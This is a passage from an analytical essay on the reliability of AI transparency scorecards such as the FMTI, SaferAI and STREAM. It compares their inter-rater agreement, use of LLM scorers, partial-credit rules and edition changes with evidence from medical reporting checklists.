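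Training helped less than it had with CONSORT. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, spent about 40 hours practising and writing instructions for one review. Agreement on the overall verdict was then 0.11 for the first five studies and 0.42 for the other 11. The instructions also cut the average time per study from 168.5 minutes to 41, but the final agreement was still only about half of what Ko and colleagues achieved. The samples are small and the tasks differ in other ways, but both teams worked from detailed questions, so breaking an item into smaller questions doesn't seem to be enough for good agreement when those questions also need judgement.

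Results for an older version of the tool show more clearly which items cause trouble. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compares two sets of ratings for 109 physical therapy trials. Kappa was 0.62 for sequence generation (how the investigators produced the random order of treatments) and −0.04 for "other bias", a catch-all category. In *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias*, a survey of the tool's users, incomplete outcome data and selective reporting stand out as the hardest areas to assess.

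Scorers can agree more easily on whether a method for generating random numbers is adequate, because the method is either in the paper or not, and a reader can recognise an acceptable one. Selective reporting is harder to judge because the reader has to work out what the investigators measured but left out, and the paper is a poor source for that. Catch-all categories are harder still to agree on, because scorers may be looking for different problems.

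AI checklists contain both sorts of item. One FMTI item is whether the developer has openly released the model's weights, which anyone can verify by trying to download them. Another is whether the developer describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the data. STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, includes an item on whether a report describes "in sufficient detail" how testers drew out the model's abilities. Reed and colleagues found that applying STREAM required some subjective judgement even with a detailed rubric, and they expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their marks.

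Scorers may still agree about a demanding item because no company comes close to meeting it. In 2025, none of the 13 companies received the FMTI's point for disclosing how much their training data overlaps with the tests whose results they report. Easy zeros like these raise percent agreement, but they are little evidence of whether the scorers would agree on a borderline case. An index of secretive companies can therefore look more reliable than an index of companies that disclose a fair amount.

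### The FMTI's disputed points

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that the FMTI's two scorers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions, with a kappa of 0.67. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports agreement on 85.3% of 1,400 decisions. In 2025 the scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, the highest rate so far according to Wan and colleagues.

Kappa for 2025 depends on how many points the scorers awarded before the companies replied. The final average was 40.69 after an average rise of 9.71, so the initial average was about 31. If both scorers awarded 31% of the points, then

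$$p_e = 0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 0.572, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} \approx 0.75$$

The result depends little on the assumed share. Kappa would be 0.72 with a share of 25% and 0.78 with a share of 41%. The method also gives a plausible result for 2023. That year's published kappa of 0.67 implies that the scorers awarded about a third of the points, close to the final average of 37.

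So agreement was probably better in 2025 even after allowing for chance, but it isn't clear that the scorers had become more consistent. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The team had also made several of the old rules more specific, which could have raised agreement by itself.

Most readers will care how far the disputes could move a company's total. The 138 disputes average 10.6 points per company. If each dispute was equally likely to favour either scorer, most of them cancel out, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10.6}$, or about 3.3 points. If one scorer was stricter in every dispute, the totals differ by an average of 10.6 points. Kappa would be about 0.75 or 0.76 in both cases, so it does not indicate which is closer to the truth.

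The gaps between companies in the middle of the ranking are about as large as these differences. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the rest come from Wan and colleagues.

| Company | Score | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 |
| Google | 41 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 |
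| Meta | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 8 |

In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 reproduce their average of 40.69.

If a single person had scored each company, with random errors, two companies would need to be about 6.4 points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. None of the seven companies in the table leads the next by that much. If resolving the two scorers' disagreements reduces error as much as averaging their scores would, the threshold falls to about 4.5 points, which Anthropic's lead over Google and Meta's lead over Alibaba barely exceed. The order of neighbouring companies among Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta is much less certain. Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI and the 20-point gap between AI21 Labs, in third place, and Anthropic exceed both thresholds.

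These thresholds are probably too low for companies in the middle of the table. IBM disclosed nearly everything and Midjourney very little, so scorers would have had less to disagree about with those two. The companies in between may well have had more than 10.6 disputes each.

A consistently strict scorer would distort the scores more than the ranking. If the same two people scored all 13 companies, the strict one would lower every total, but the order would mostly stay the same. If different members of the team scored different companies, a company's rank would depend partly on who scored it. Wan and colleagues describe the scorers only as two members of the team. They mention that a few scores changed later because the team standardised how it applied the rules across companies, so the scoring had been at least somewhat uneven.

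Agreement looks much better when measured by the ICC. The final scores of the 13 companies have a variance of about 580, while random disputes add a variance of about 5.3 to a single scorer's totals, which puts the ICC at 0.99. With the same disputes, the ICC for the seven companies in the table is about 0.9. It is higher for the full list mainly because IBM scored 95 and two companies scored 14, a gap large enough to show up even with imprecise scoring.

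### Why consensus does not show reliability

The two FMTI scorers discuss each disputed item and record a single mark, so their final agreement is 100%. The same is true of any team that settles all its differences, however much its members disagreed at first. Discussion often improves the marks, because one scorer can point out a sentence the other overlooked. But if both read the same sentence and disagreed about whether it was enough, the outcome may depend on who argued better or who was more senior, and another pair could easily settle it the other way.

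In the study of 109 physical therapy trials, two outside reviewers, who did not know Cochrane's ratings, agreed on a rating for each trial. The researchers then compared these consensus ratings with the ones published in 17 Cochrane reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02, so the two groups agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Anyone who saw only the outside pair's consensus ratings would have had no reason to doubt them.

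Some teams never had two independent sets of scores. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of the Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials*, kept discussing what the items meant while they scored 27 diabetes trials. They declined to calculate agreement because the result would be "meaningless and confounded by learning effects". Their reason is fair, and declining was more candid than publishing a high figure from the end of such a process.

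The FMTI's 89.4% agreement rate measures how often two colleagues gave the same score before discussing it. To measure how reliable the consensus scores are, a second pair would have to score the same companies from the same material, settle their own disagreements, and only then compare their totals with the first pair's.

### Agreement that outsiders cannot calculate

The other three scorecards lack even a figure of that kind. FLI keeps its seven experts' individual grades confidential, so readers see only the average. If the experts' grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the average of seven would have a standard error of about 0.26, almost the gap between a C and a C+. FLI could publish the spread for each grade without revealing how each expert graded.

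SaferAI staff reviewed the scores, but nobody independently rescored the items, so there is no second set of marks to compare with the first. Review is a good way to catch blunders, but a reviewer who already sees a mark of 50% is likely to ask whether 50% is defensible. It often will be, even if the reviewer would have given 25% from scratch.

STREAM's procedure would have allowed a proper test of agreement. Two analysts independently scored the reports for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the authors then met to settle the differences, in a few cases by majority vote. But Reed and colleagues publish the agreed marks without a kappa, and only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were short of time. They also publish a rationale for each mark, so readers can challenge individual decisions. The rationales are arguably more useful than a kappa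 to someone interested in a single item, but they don't show how often a second scorer would have decided differently.

### How independent the scorers are

Scorers who work separately may still agree because they share a background. All three of STREAM's scorers had helped to write STREAM, and the FMTI team writes the rules that its members apply. People who spent months debating what an item should mean will probably agree about it more often than two strangers with the same rulebook. Similarly, the head and neck researchers agreed more often once they had written their guide. Scorers, whether people or language models, also agree when they misread an item in the same way. The FMTI's 89.4% agreement is therefore probably higher than a regulator's staff would achieve at first.

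Scorers' ties to the companies they score are a separate problem. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, and then scored that framework along with 11 others. Even in good faith, someone who helped draft a vague sentence knows what it was supposed to mean and may give it credit that a stranger would not. SaferAI's advice may also have followed its own idea of a good framework, in which case G42 would score better even with a neutral scorer.

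The FMTI team also has ties, which it discloses in some detail. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani, who leads the index, is also an author of the EU's Code of Practice, and the paper compares the scores of companies that signed the Code with those that didn't. Readers can take these ties into account, but they can't tell from the disclosures how much to adjust for them.

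A team can measure some kinds of favouritism by hiding the author's identity. Prady and colleagues blacked out the date, journal and authors on the papers they gave to one of their two scorers, and let the other scorer see everything. For papers from the mid-1990s, the scorer who saw everything gave STRICTA scores that were 13.4 percentage points higher. Prady and colleagues attributed the gap to chance, because the two had mostly scored different papers and there was no such gap in the later periods. An author of STRICTA settled the scorers' disputes, so medical researchers don't always use neutral referees either.

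Masking would be harder for AI reports, because a scorer who follows the field would recognise Claude or Gemini from the tests described, even with every name blacked out. But a team could at least mask single passages, such as a company's answer on how it acquires data, and give them to someone who has not seen the rest of the report.

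## Scoring by language models

A language model can mark hundreds of items cheaply, and a team can show it one passage at a time. But its scores need the same checks as a human scorer's, and it makes some mistakes more often than people do.

### How the Atlas scores a model

Mamirov and colleagues wrote a program that works through the Atlas checklist for one AI model at a time. For each item, such as jailbreaks, the program takes four steps:

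1. It writes search queries about that item and that model.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's search service, which returns excerpts from publicly available sources.
3. It gives the excerpts to three language models. Each separately labels the item "detailed" (specific, substantive information), "mentioned" (superficial or vague information) or "absent" (no relevant information found).
4. It keeps the label that most of the three chose.

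The program then turns the labels into points, weights the points and adds them up. With three labels to choose from, the three models can each pick a different one, and Mamirov and colleagues don't explain what happens in that case.

If the checklist has 36 items, scoring 50 models takes 5,400 labels. The total cost was less than $3, including the search, or about a twentieth of a cent per label. That would pay for reading a few excerpts, but hardly for reading a long system card for every item. An "absent" label may therefore mean that the developer didn't disclose the information or that the search missed the right page.

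Mamirov and colleagues say they "validated" the program on vision, multimodal, open-source and closed-source models, meaning only that it ran on all of these kinds. They don't report a comparison with human scorers, how often the three models agreed, or whether a second run would give the same scores. They also don't name the three models, so readers can't tell whether a company's own model helped to score that company.

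### Searching for disclosures

Wan and colleagues on the FMTI team tested the search step with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. They ran it on the six companies that had not written their own reports. For each item, the agent could search the company's own sites up to ten times and extract the text of any PDF it found. Team members then compared its findings with their own.

The agent missed information that the team had found on 4 to 16 items per company, and found more than the team on 8 to 17. It came out ahead for every company except Alibaba, where each side found more on 16 items. The averages per company differ a lot between the three domains:

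| Domain | Items where the team found more | Items where the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, labour, computing power) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (use after release) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 items | 8 | 13 |

Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information tends to be in a few documents, such as model cards, that require close reading. Downstream information is scattered. A company may describe its usage policy, bug bounty and whistleblower protections on three different sites, though each page is easy to understand once found. An agent that starts a new search for every item is good at finding such pages, but it can easily miss a relevant sentence deep in a long PDF if the wording doesn't match its query.

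The upstream misses are more serious than they look because these companies disclose so little about that domain. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points.

The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and the team often needed expert knowledge to tell. The team's own mistakes were mostly omissions. People checked everything the agent found before it went into an FMTI report, whereas in the Atlas only the three language models can catch a misleading excerpt before it affects the score.

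Wan and colleagues didn't use the agent to set any published score. The agent did mark each item 0 or 1, so they had 600 marks that they could have compared with the team's, but they published only the comparison of the information found.

### Noticing what is missing

A scorer who looks for gaps in disclosure has to notice what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on the notes that AI software drafts from a doctor's conversation with a patient. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one version containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Language models then read the transcript of the conversation and judged each note.

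Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half, so that guessing would yield 0.50. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. When given notes one at a time, the version that did best on missing facts flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, so its warnings were nearly useless.

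According to Fox and colleagues, the judge has more trouble detecting omissions than invented facts because an omission leaves no sentence to compare with the transcript. Asking the same judge eight times and combining its answers raised the result for omissions by only 0.04 on average. Physicians may not share this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both.

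The judge performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. On a smaller set of pairs that Fox and colleagues had held back for testing, this method scored 0.79 for omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge. About a third of the gain came from having the list, and the rest came from giving a separate verdict on each fact.

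This is encouraging for scorecards, because a checklist already specifies what to look for. The Atlas has its models check whether a system card covers one topic at a time, such as jailbreaks or hallucinations, rather than look for anything missing. The near-chance results for ordinary judges therefore don't directly apply.

But many items are so broad that the model must still work out what is missing. It may find a paragraph on jailbreaks and label the item "detailed" without noticing that the developer left out the number of attempts or the success rate. In the clinical notes, the hardest omissions to detect were those where the main statement of a fact was gone but a second mention remained. A rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was absent detected none of 57 such cases. Similarly, a developer might mention outside testing in the introduction to a system card and never describe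 it. Even the best method in the study found only 37% of all the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. It cost $0.046 for each short note, almost as much as the Atlas spends on all the items for one AI model.

Fox and colleagues also had models judge how much each missing fact mattered. Two successive models of one family, grading the same facts without written instructions, agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, two graders from different families reached 0.66. These figures measure agreement on how serious an omission was, not on whether there was one. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, because the second comparison used different graders and a different set of facts.

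The severity of an omission matters because even a good note leaves out some of what was said. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes that lacked facts of only moderate importance, they caught 59% of the notes with a planted omission but also flagged 36% of the complete notes. Similarly, whoever scores an incomplete disclosure must decide whether the missing part is important enough to withhold the point. The Atlas's one-line definitions of "detailed" and "mentioned" give its models little guidance on this.

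### Tests on medical checklists

Medical researchers have compared language models with human scorers, which the Atlas did not do. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had 16 models check 150 trial papers for 37 CONSORT items, and compared the answers with marks that experts had agreed on. For each kind of answer they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds (1 is perfect). The best models scored about 0.88 on items that were adequately reported. No model scored above 0.385 on items that were missing or badly reported.

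The instructions probably contributed to this gap. He and colleagues told the models to list only the items that failed or didn't apply, so any item a model overlooked counted as adequately reported. Their summary figures are also slightly inconsistent. One model is listed with an accuracy of 80.6% and a kappa of 0.28, but with this mix of answers, that accuracy implies a kappa of at least 0.36.

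The errors ran the other way in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025). The study gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the whole paper with one CONSORT item at a time, and asked for a reason and then a verdict. On 50 trials that experts had already annotated, 97% of the items the model marked as reported were in the paper, but it recognised only 77% of the reported items. Together with its accuracy of 81%, these figures imply that it caught about 93% of the omissions, and that roughly two in five of the items it called missing had been reported.

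Disclosure scores would usually be too high with the first method and too low with the second. The form of the question is a likely cause, but it may not explain the whole difference because the studies also used different models and papers.

The two teams also disagreed about how to score CONSORT items on events that may never have happened, such as a change to the trial's methods. When a paper doesn't mention any change, He and colleagues count this as a failure to report, and they marked models wrong for answering "not applicable", whereas Srinivasan and colleagues consider the item not applicable and marked their model wrong for calling it unreported. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four such items before analysing 21,041 trials. AI scorecards have similar items, such as the FMTI's on major security incidents, where a company that doesn't mention any may have had none.

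Accuracy also varies greatly between items. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a 21-item checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. On 38 papers about post-traumatic stress, the models' average agreement with human experts ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the item. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) reports that two newer models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed completely with a five-person panel on standard formatting items in STROBE but less on complex questions of method, and attributes the lower agreement to the models' reliance on surface-level information.

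The choice of model can affect a score more than most real differences between papers do. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave the same 20 trials and the same instructions to three models. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, and disagreed most on whether it explained why the trial ended. No human scored these papers, so the study can't show which model was right. ChatGPT-4o was probably too generous, since in the study by He and colleagues its underlying model, GPT-4o, was among the worst at finding omissions.

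Language models seem to score too high more often than too low. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research on automating medical guidelines, describes a comparison in which language models scored documents about 25% higher than people did on RIGHT, a reporting checklist.

### When the models share a mistake

Mamirov and colleagues rely on the majority vote to make their labels trustworthy. A vote helps if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 10%. But if all three misread the same 15% of items, and each makes independent errors on the rest that bring its total to 20%, the majority is wrong on about 16%.

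| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| All three agree | 52% | 86% |
| The majority is wrong | 10% | 16% |

The models in the second column agree with each other far more often, but their majority verdict is worse. Reporting only the agreement between models would make the second system look better.

Models can make the same errors because they learned from similar text, misinterpret an item's wording in the same way, or read the same incomplete evidence. The Atlas is exposed to the last problem by design, because all three of its models are given the same search results. If the search misses a relevant page, three votes for "absent" are no more reliable than one.

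The program used by van der Kuil and colleagues resembles the Atlas. For each item, it retrieved the ten most relevant passages of a paper and gave them to all five language models. The models were least accurate on a misleadingly worded item, which asked whether the paper included plots for each statistical model that its authors had tested. They often found one plot and answered yes, while the human experts required a plot for every statistical model. The models' average accuracy on this item was about 10%, so a majority of the five must have been wrong on at least five papers in six.

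Van der Kuil and colleagues then rewrote the checklist, splitting some items and making others more specific. Agreement among the five models and the human expert rose from a kappa of 0.41 to about 0.60. Part of the gain, however, came from dropping four troublesome items, including the one about plots.

Better agreement on individual items didn't guarantee a better ranking. For the 38 papers on post-traumatic stress, the revision raised GPT-5 mini's kappa with the experts from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The fall may be due to chance because there were so few papers, and van der Kuil and colleagues had to convert the experts' old marks to fit the new items. Still, anyone who wants to publish an automatic ranking of AI companies should check the ranking against human scores, as well as the marks on individual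 items.

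## What happens when the rule for an item changes

When van der Kuil and colleagues reworded their checklist, some scores changed because the models misread fewer items. A new rule can also change a score without any misreading. In *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19*, Grüßer, Eißing and colleagues (2023) checked 127 papers against CONSORT. One item covers both the trial's limitations and possible bias. Of the 127 papers, 110 discussed limitations, but only 27 of those also discussed possible bias. The team required both, so 21% of the papers met the item. If either had been enough, 87% would have met it.

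Earlier studies had scored the same items of TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for prediction models, differently. To make scoring more uniform, Heus and colleagues (2019) split the items into separate elements in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*. They also set rules in advance for elements that don't apply and for information that authors give in another publication. Designers of AI scorecards have to make the same choices.

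### All of an item, or any of it

Grüßer and colleagues scored each item yes or no, and a paper got a yes only if it gave every required piece of information. They also published how many papers gave each piece, so readers can try other rules on the same papers.

| CONSORT item | Papers reporting any part | Average share of parts reported | Papers reporting all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (nine parts) | 100% | 56% | 3% |
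| Participants (recruitment, eligibility) | 98% | 63% | 28% |
| Limitations (limitations, bias) | 87% | 54% | 21% |

The average paper met 52% of all the checklist's items. It would have scored about 61% if each item had earned credit for the share of its parts that the paper reported.

The strict rule lowers scores most for items with many parts. If authors report each part 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will complete a one-part item in 80% of papers but a nine-part item in only 13%. An item can therefore look neglected just because it has many parts. Ko and colleagues checked for this in their study of generative AI trials. Only 12% of the reports fully described how the investigators acquired and selected input data, but the average report answered 46% of the questions on that subject. For human-AI interaction, the two figures were 34% and 69%. For the handling of poor-quality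 input data, they were 0% and 5%, so that gap in reporting is real under either rule.

A good argument for strictness is that some information is useless if part of it is missing. A doctor can't repeat a treatment from a paper that gives the dose but not the timing. Similarly, a laboratory can't repeat a test if it knows which questions the developer asked its model but not how many attempts the model had.

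Partial credit can change a ranking because it raises some scores more than others. Suppose that, on a ten-item checklist, model card X fully meets six items and omits four, while card Y fully meets three and partly meets seven. X scores higher if only fully met items count, but Y can score higher if partly met items earn some credit.

| Rule | Card X | Card Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only a complete answer earns credit | 60 | 30 |
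| A partial answer earns half credit | 60 | 65 |
| Any mention earns full credit | 60 | 100 |

If a card fully meets $f$ of $n$ items and partly meets $p$, and a partial answer earns a fraction $c$ of the point, its score out of 100 is

$$S = \frac{100}{n}(f + cp)$$

Card X scores 60 whatever the value of $c$, and card Y scores $30 + 70c$, so they tie when $c$ is 3/7, or about 0.43. Card X is ahead if a partial answer is worth 0.4 and behind if it is worth 0.45, and it would be hard to justify choosing one of these values over the other.

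Which card is better depends on the reader. A researcher who wants to repeat the developer's tests can use X's six full answers and perhaps none of Y's seven partial ones. A journalist looking for subjects the developer avoided will find four in X and none in Y. A scorecard can serve both readers by publishing the numbers of full, partial and missing answers.

Reed and colleagues do this for STREAM. They also took the best mark that any of their three model reports earned on each of 23 items and called the result "Best Current Practice". It satisfied eight items and partially satisfied another eight. Its score is 35% under the strict rule, 52% with half credit for partial answers and 70% with full credit for them, so this composite could look poor or fairly good depending on the rule.

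### Items that do not apply

Suppose two of the four items missing from card X don't apply to its model. A scorer who drops them divides six by eight and gives X 75. Counting them as met gives X 80, and counting them as missing leaves it at 60. Card Y scores 65 with half credit for partial answers, so the order of the two cards depends on this choice too.

Ko and colleagues dropped such items from the calculation, but this affected only nine of their 1,036 ratings. Grüßer and colleagues allowed "not applicable" for just two items. For six others, including deviations from the study plan, they counted no mention as a failure, much as He and colleagues did. Even if every failure on those six items had counted as "not applicable", overall adherence would have risen only from 52% to about 58%.

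STREAM also leaves out items that don't apply, which can favour a simpler test. A developer that compares its model with human experts has three items to meet about that comparison, while a developer without a human baseline has two. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable items (55%) for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did the same for 11 of 23 items (48%) on a related set of biology tests. Dropping items is still fairer than penalising a developer for not describing human graders it never used, as long as readers can see how many items applied.

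### Refusals, attestations and other documents

Since 2025, the FMTI has given a developer the point for information it doesn't have if the developer says so and names the party that holds it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model on another company's cloud service and would need that company's data to report its energy use. They generally also give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about the obligation.

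This rule is fair to companies, but it changes what a point means. Writer received all five points for usage data and IBM four, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had explained that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models, which presumably earned them some of these points. Writer's 100% therefore doesn't mean that its usage figures are public.

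Companies that have the information for an item but decline to publish it get no point. Anthropic's report used the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 items. Google acknowledged not disclosing the information for 30 items, and Amazon for 33. If all these statements had earned the point, and none already had, Anthropic would have risen from 46 to 73, Amazon from 39 to 72 and Google from 41 to 71. All three would have overtaken AI21 Labs, which came third with 66.

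Some refusals are more informative than others. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Readers can at least assess that argument, whereas Anthropic uses the same sentence whatever the subject. But if a rule rewarded reasons, scorers would have to distinguish good ones from boilerplate, and they would probably disagree about that more than about whether a number is present.

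McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, chose a different solution because some details of biological tests could help an attacker. They recommend that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the model report. When Reed and colleagues applied the standard, they counted an element as met if the developer explained that it was withholding sensitive details and provided such a statement. This is more demanding than giving a reason, since someone outside the company has seen the evidence. But the public still doesn't see the details and has to trust the outsider's competence and independence.

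Scorers must also decide which documents to consult. Grüßer and colleagues did not consult study protocols, and accepted supplementary material only if the paper specifically pointed to it. Ko and colleagues consulted protocols and trial registrations when they extracted their data. A paper whose details are in a separate protocol could therefore score higher in Ko and colleagues' study than in Grüßer and colleagues'.

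Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI changed the rule on which documents count between editions. Their first assessment, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers, while the later one uses only safety frameworks. For example, they note that Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find new risks in a 2022 paper. If the practice isn't in the current framework, outsiders can't tell whether the company still follows it. They add that searching everything could favour large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons for a scorecard of commitments, but the change means that a company's score could fall between the two editions without any change in what it had published. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their methodology fixed so others can track progress, but this can only apply from the new edition onwards.

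### STREAM and SaferAI on real passages

STREAM and SaferAI both give partial credit, but they define it differently. Each STREAM item lists "minimum" elements and "full credit" elements. A report partially satisfies the item if it contains every minimum element, and satisfies it if it also contains all or most of the full credit elements. A report that lacks even one minimum element gets "not satisfied", whatever else it contains.

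OpenAI's o3 report is an example of this distinction. It gives results for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work, and states that OpenAI used a "single select multiple choice" format. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. The relevant STREAM item covers the question type, the scoring method and any departure from the test's usual method.

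A scorer who accepts any mention would give the point because the report names the format, but an all-or-nothing scorer would withhold it because the report doesn't explain how the format affects the result. Under STREAM, the passage would earn partial credit if naming the format were a minimum element and the explanation were needed only for full credit.

The missing explanation was the most useful part, because the two formats give different pictures of progress. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so a scorer has to decide whether a company can lose credit for not mentioning a standard that did not yet exist.

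SaferAI's scale for each item has seven steps, which Stelling and colleagues define mostly with adjectives:

| Score | How well the framework covers the item |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no details |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with decent information |
| 75% | Well addressed, with substantial detail |
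| 90% | Addressed excellently, with comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

One item is whether a company justifies leaving some kinds of risk out of its framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because, it says, studies of how likely these risks are remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere scored at most 10% on this item.

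Going by the table alone, 25% would be at least as defensible, because the passage names the excluded risks and gives a reason. The scorers may have found the reason weak, with some justification, since immature research doesn't show that a risk is small. But that would be a judgement about quality, and SaferAI intends to score only whether the information is present. The higher scores depend even more on quality. To earn 75%, an approach has to demonstrate "expertise and careful consideration", which nobody can establish by checking whether a sentence is there. Under a yes-or-no rule, Cohere would have received either the full point or nothing.

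Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always sharp. Moving an item across it changes that item's score by 25 percentage points. If all 65 items counted equally, each move would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three would be enough to cancel a one-point lead. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point (34% to 33%), as Meta does Google DeepMind (21% to 20%).

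STREAM's lists are probably easier to apply consistently, because a scorer can go through the elements one at a time. But they take more work to write, and they can't easily distinguish an excellent answer from an adequate one. SaferAI's scale can make that distinction, but scorers have to tell "decent" from "limited" information 780 times.

### The FMTI's fall from 58 to 41

The average FMTI score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cited the new edition as evidence that transparency had declined, and the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, summarised it as "Companies score worse this year". Both statements are true of the scores, but the drop doesn't by itself show that companies disclosed less. The FMTI team had changed the items and the set of companies, and it wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral,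 which had written their own in 2024.

Two of these changes are easy to remove from the comparison by averaging the scores of the same companies in both years.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Nine companies scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Seven companies that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

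Most of the fall therefore came from the change in which companies were scored. The five companies the team no longer scored had averaged a little over 60 in 2024, while the four new ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

The last row shows little change because large gains and losses nearly cancel out. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. The row also excludes Mistral, whose flagship model had open weights in 2024 but not in 2025, which was a real loss of openness regardless of who wrote the report.

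The remaining problem is that the items changed. The team kept nine unchanged, added 55 new ones, and derived 36 from old items by modifying, splitting or merging them. Some of the derived items are much stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training, and only seven companies did. Similarly, an evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and the prompts.

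Other items became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, rather than every source, and they can earn points for naming whoever holds the information they lack. It's unclear whether the 2025 checklist is harder overall. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost or gained points.

In 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* aimed to track whether companies become more or less transparent over time, and also announced that future editions would adjust the items as AI and AI policy changed. Both aims are sensible. Without updates, for example, a checklist from 2023 would have no items on the protocols that AI agents use. But as the items change, the checklist gradually stops measuring the same thing.

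### Linking two editions with common items

Organisations that run school exams face the same difficulty, because they can't reuse an entire exam every year. One solution is to repeat some of the previous year's questions. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the whole exam, the new exam is probably harder. If they do worse on the repeated questions too, they probably know less.

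For the FMTI, the simplest calculation of this kind compares the same companies in both years:

$$\text{change due to the rules} = \text{change in total score} - \text{change on common items}$$

with both changes in percentage points. The nine repeat companies' average total fell by about 6 points. Suppose that they had met 60% of the nine common items in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Their disclosure would then have fallen by 10 points, and the new checklist would have been about 4 points easier than the old one. If they had met 60% in both years, the whole fall of 6 points would have come from harder rules.

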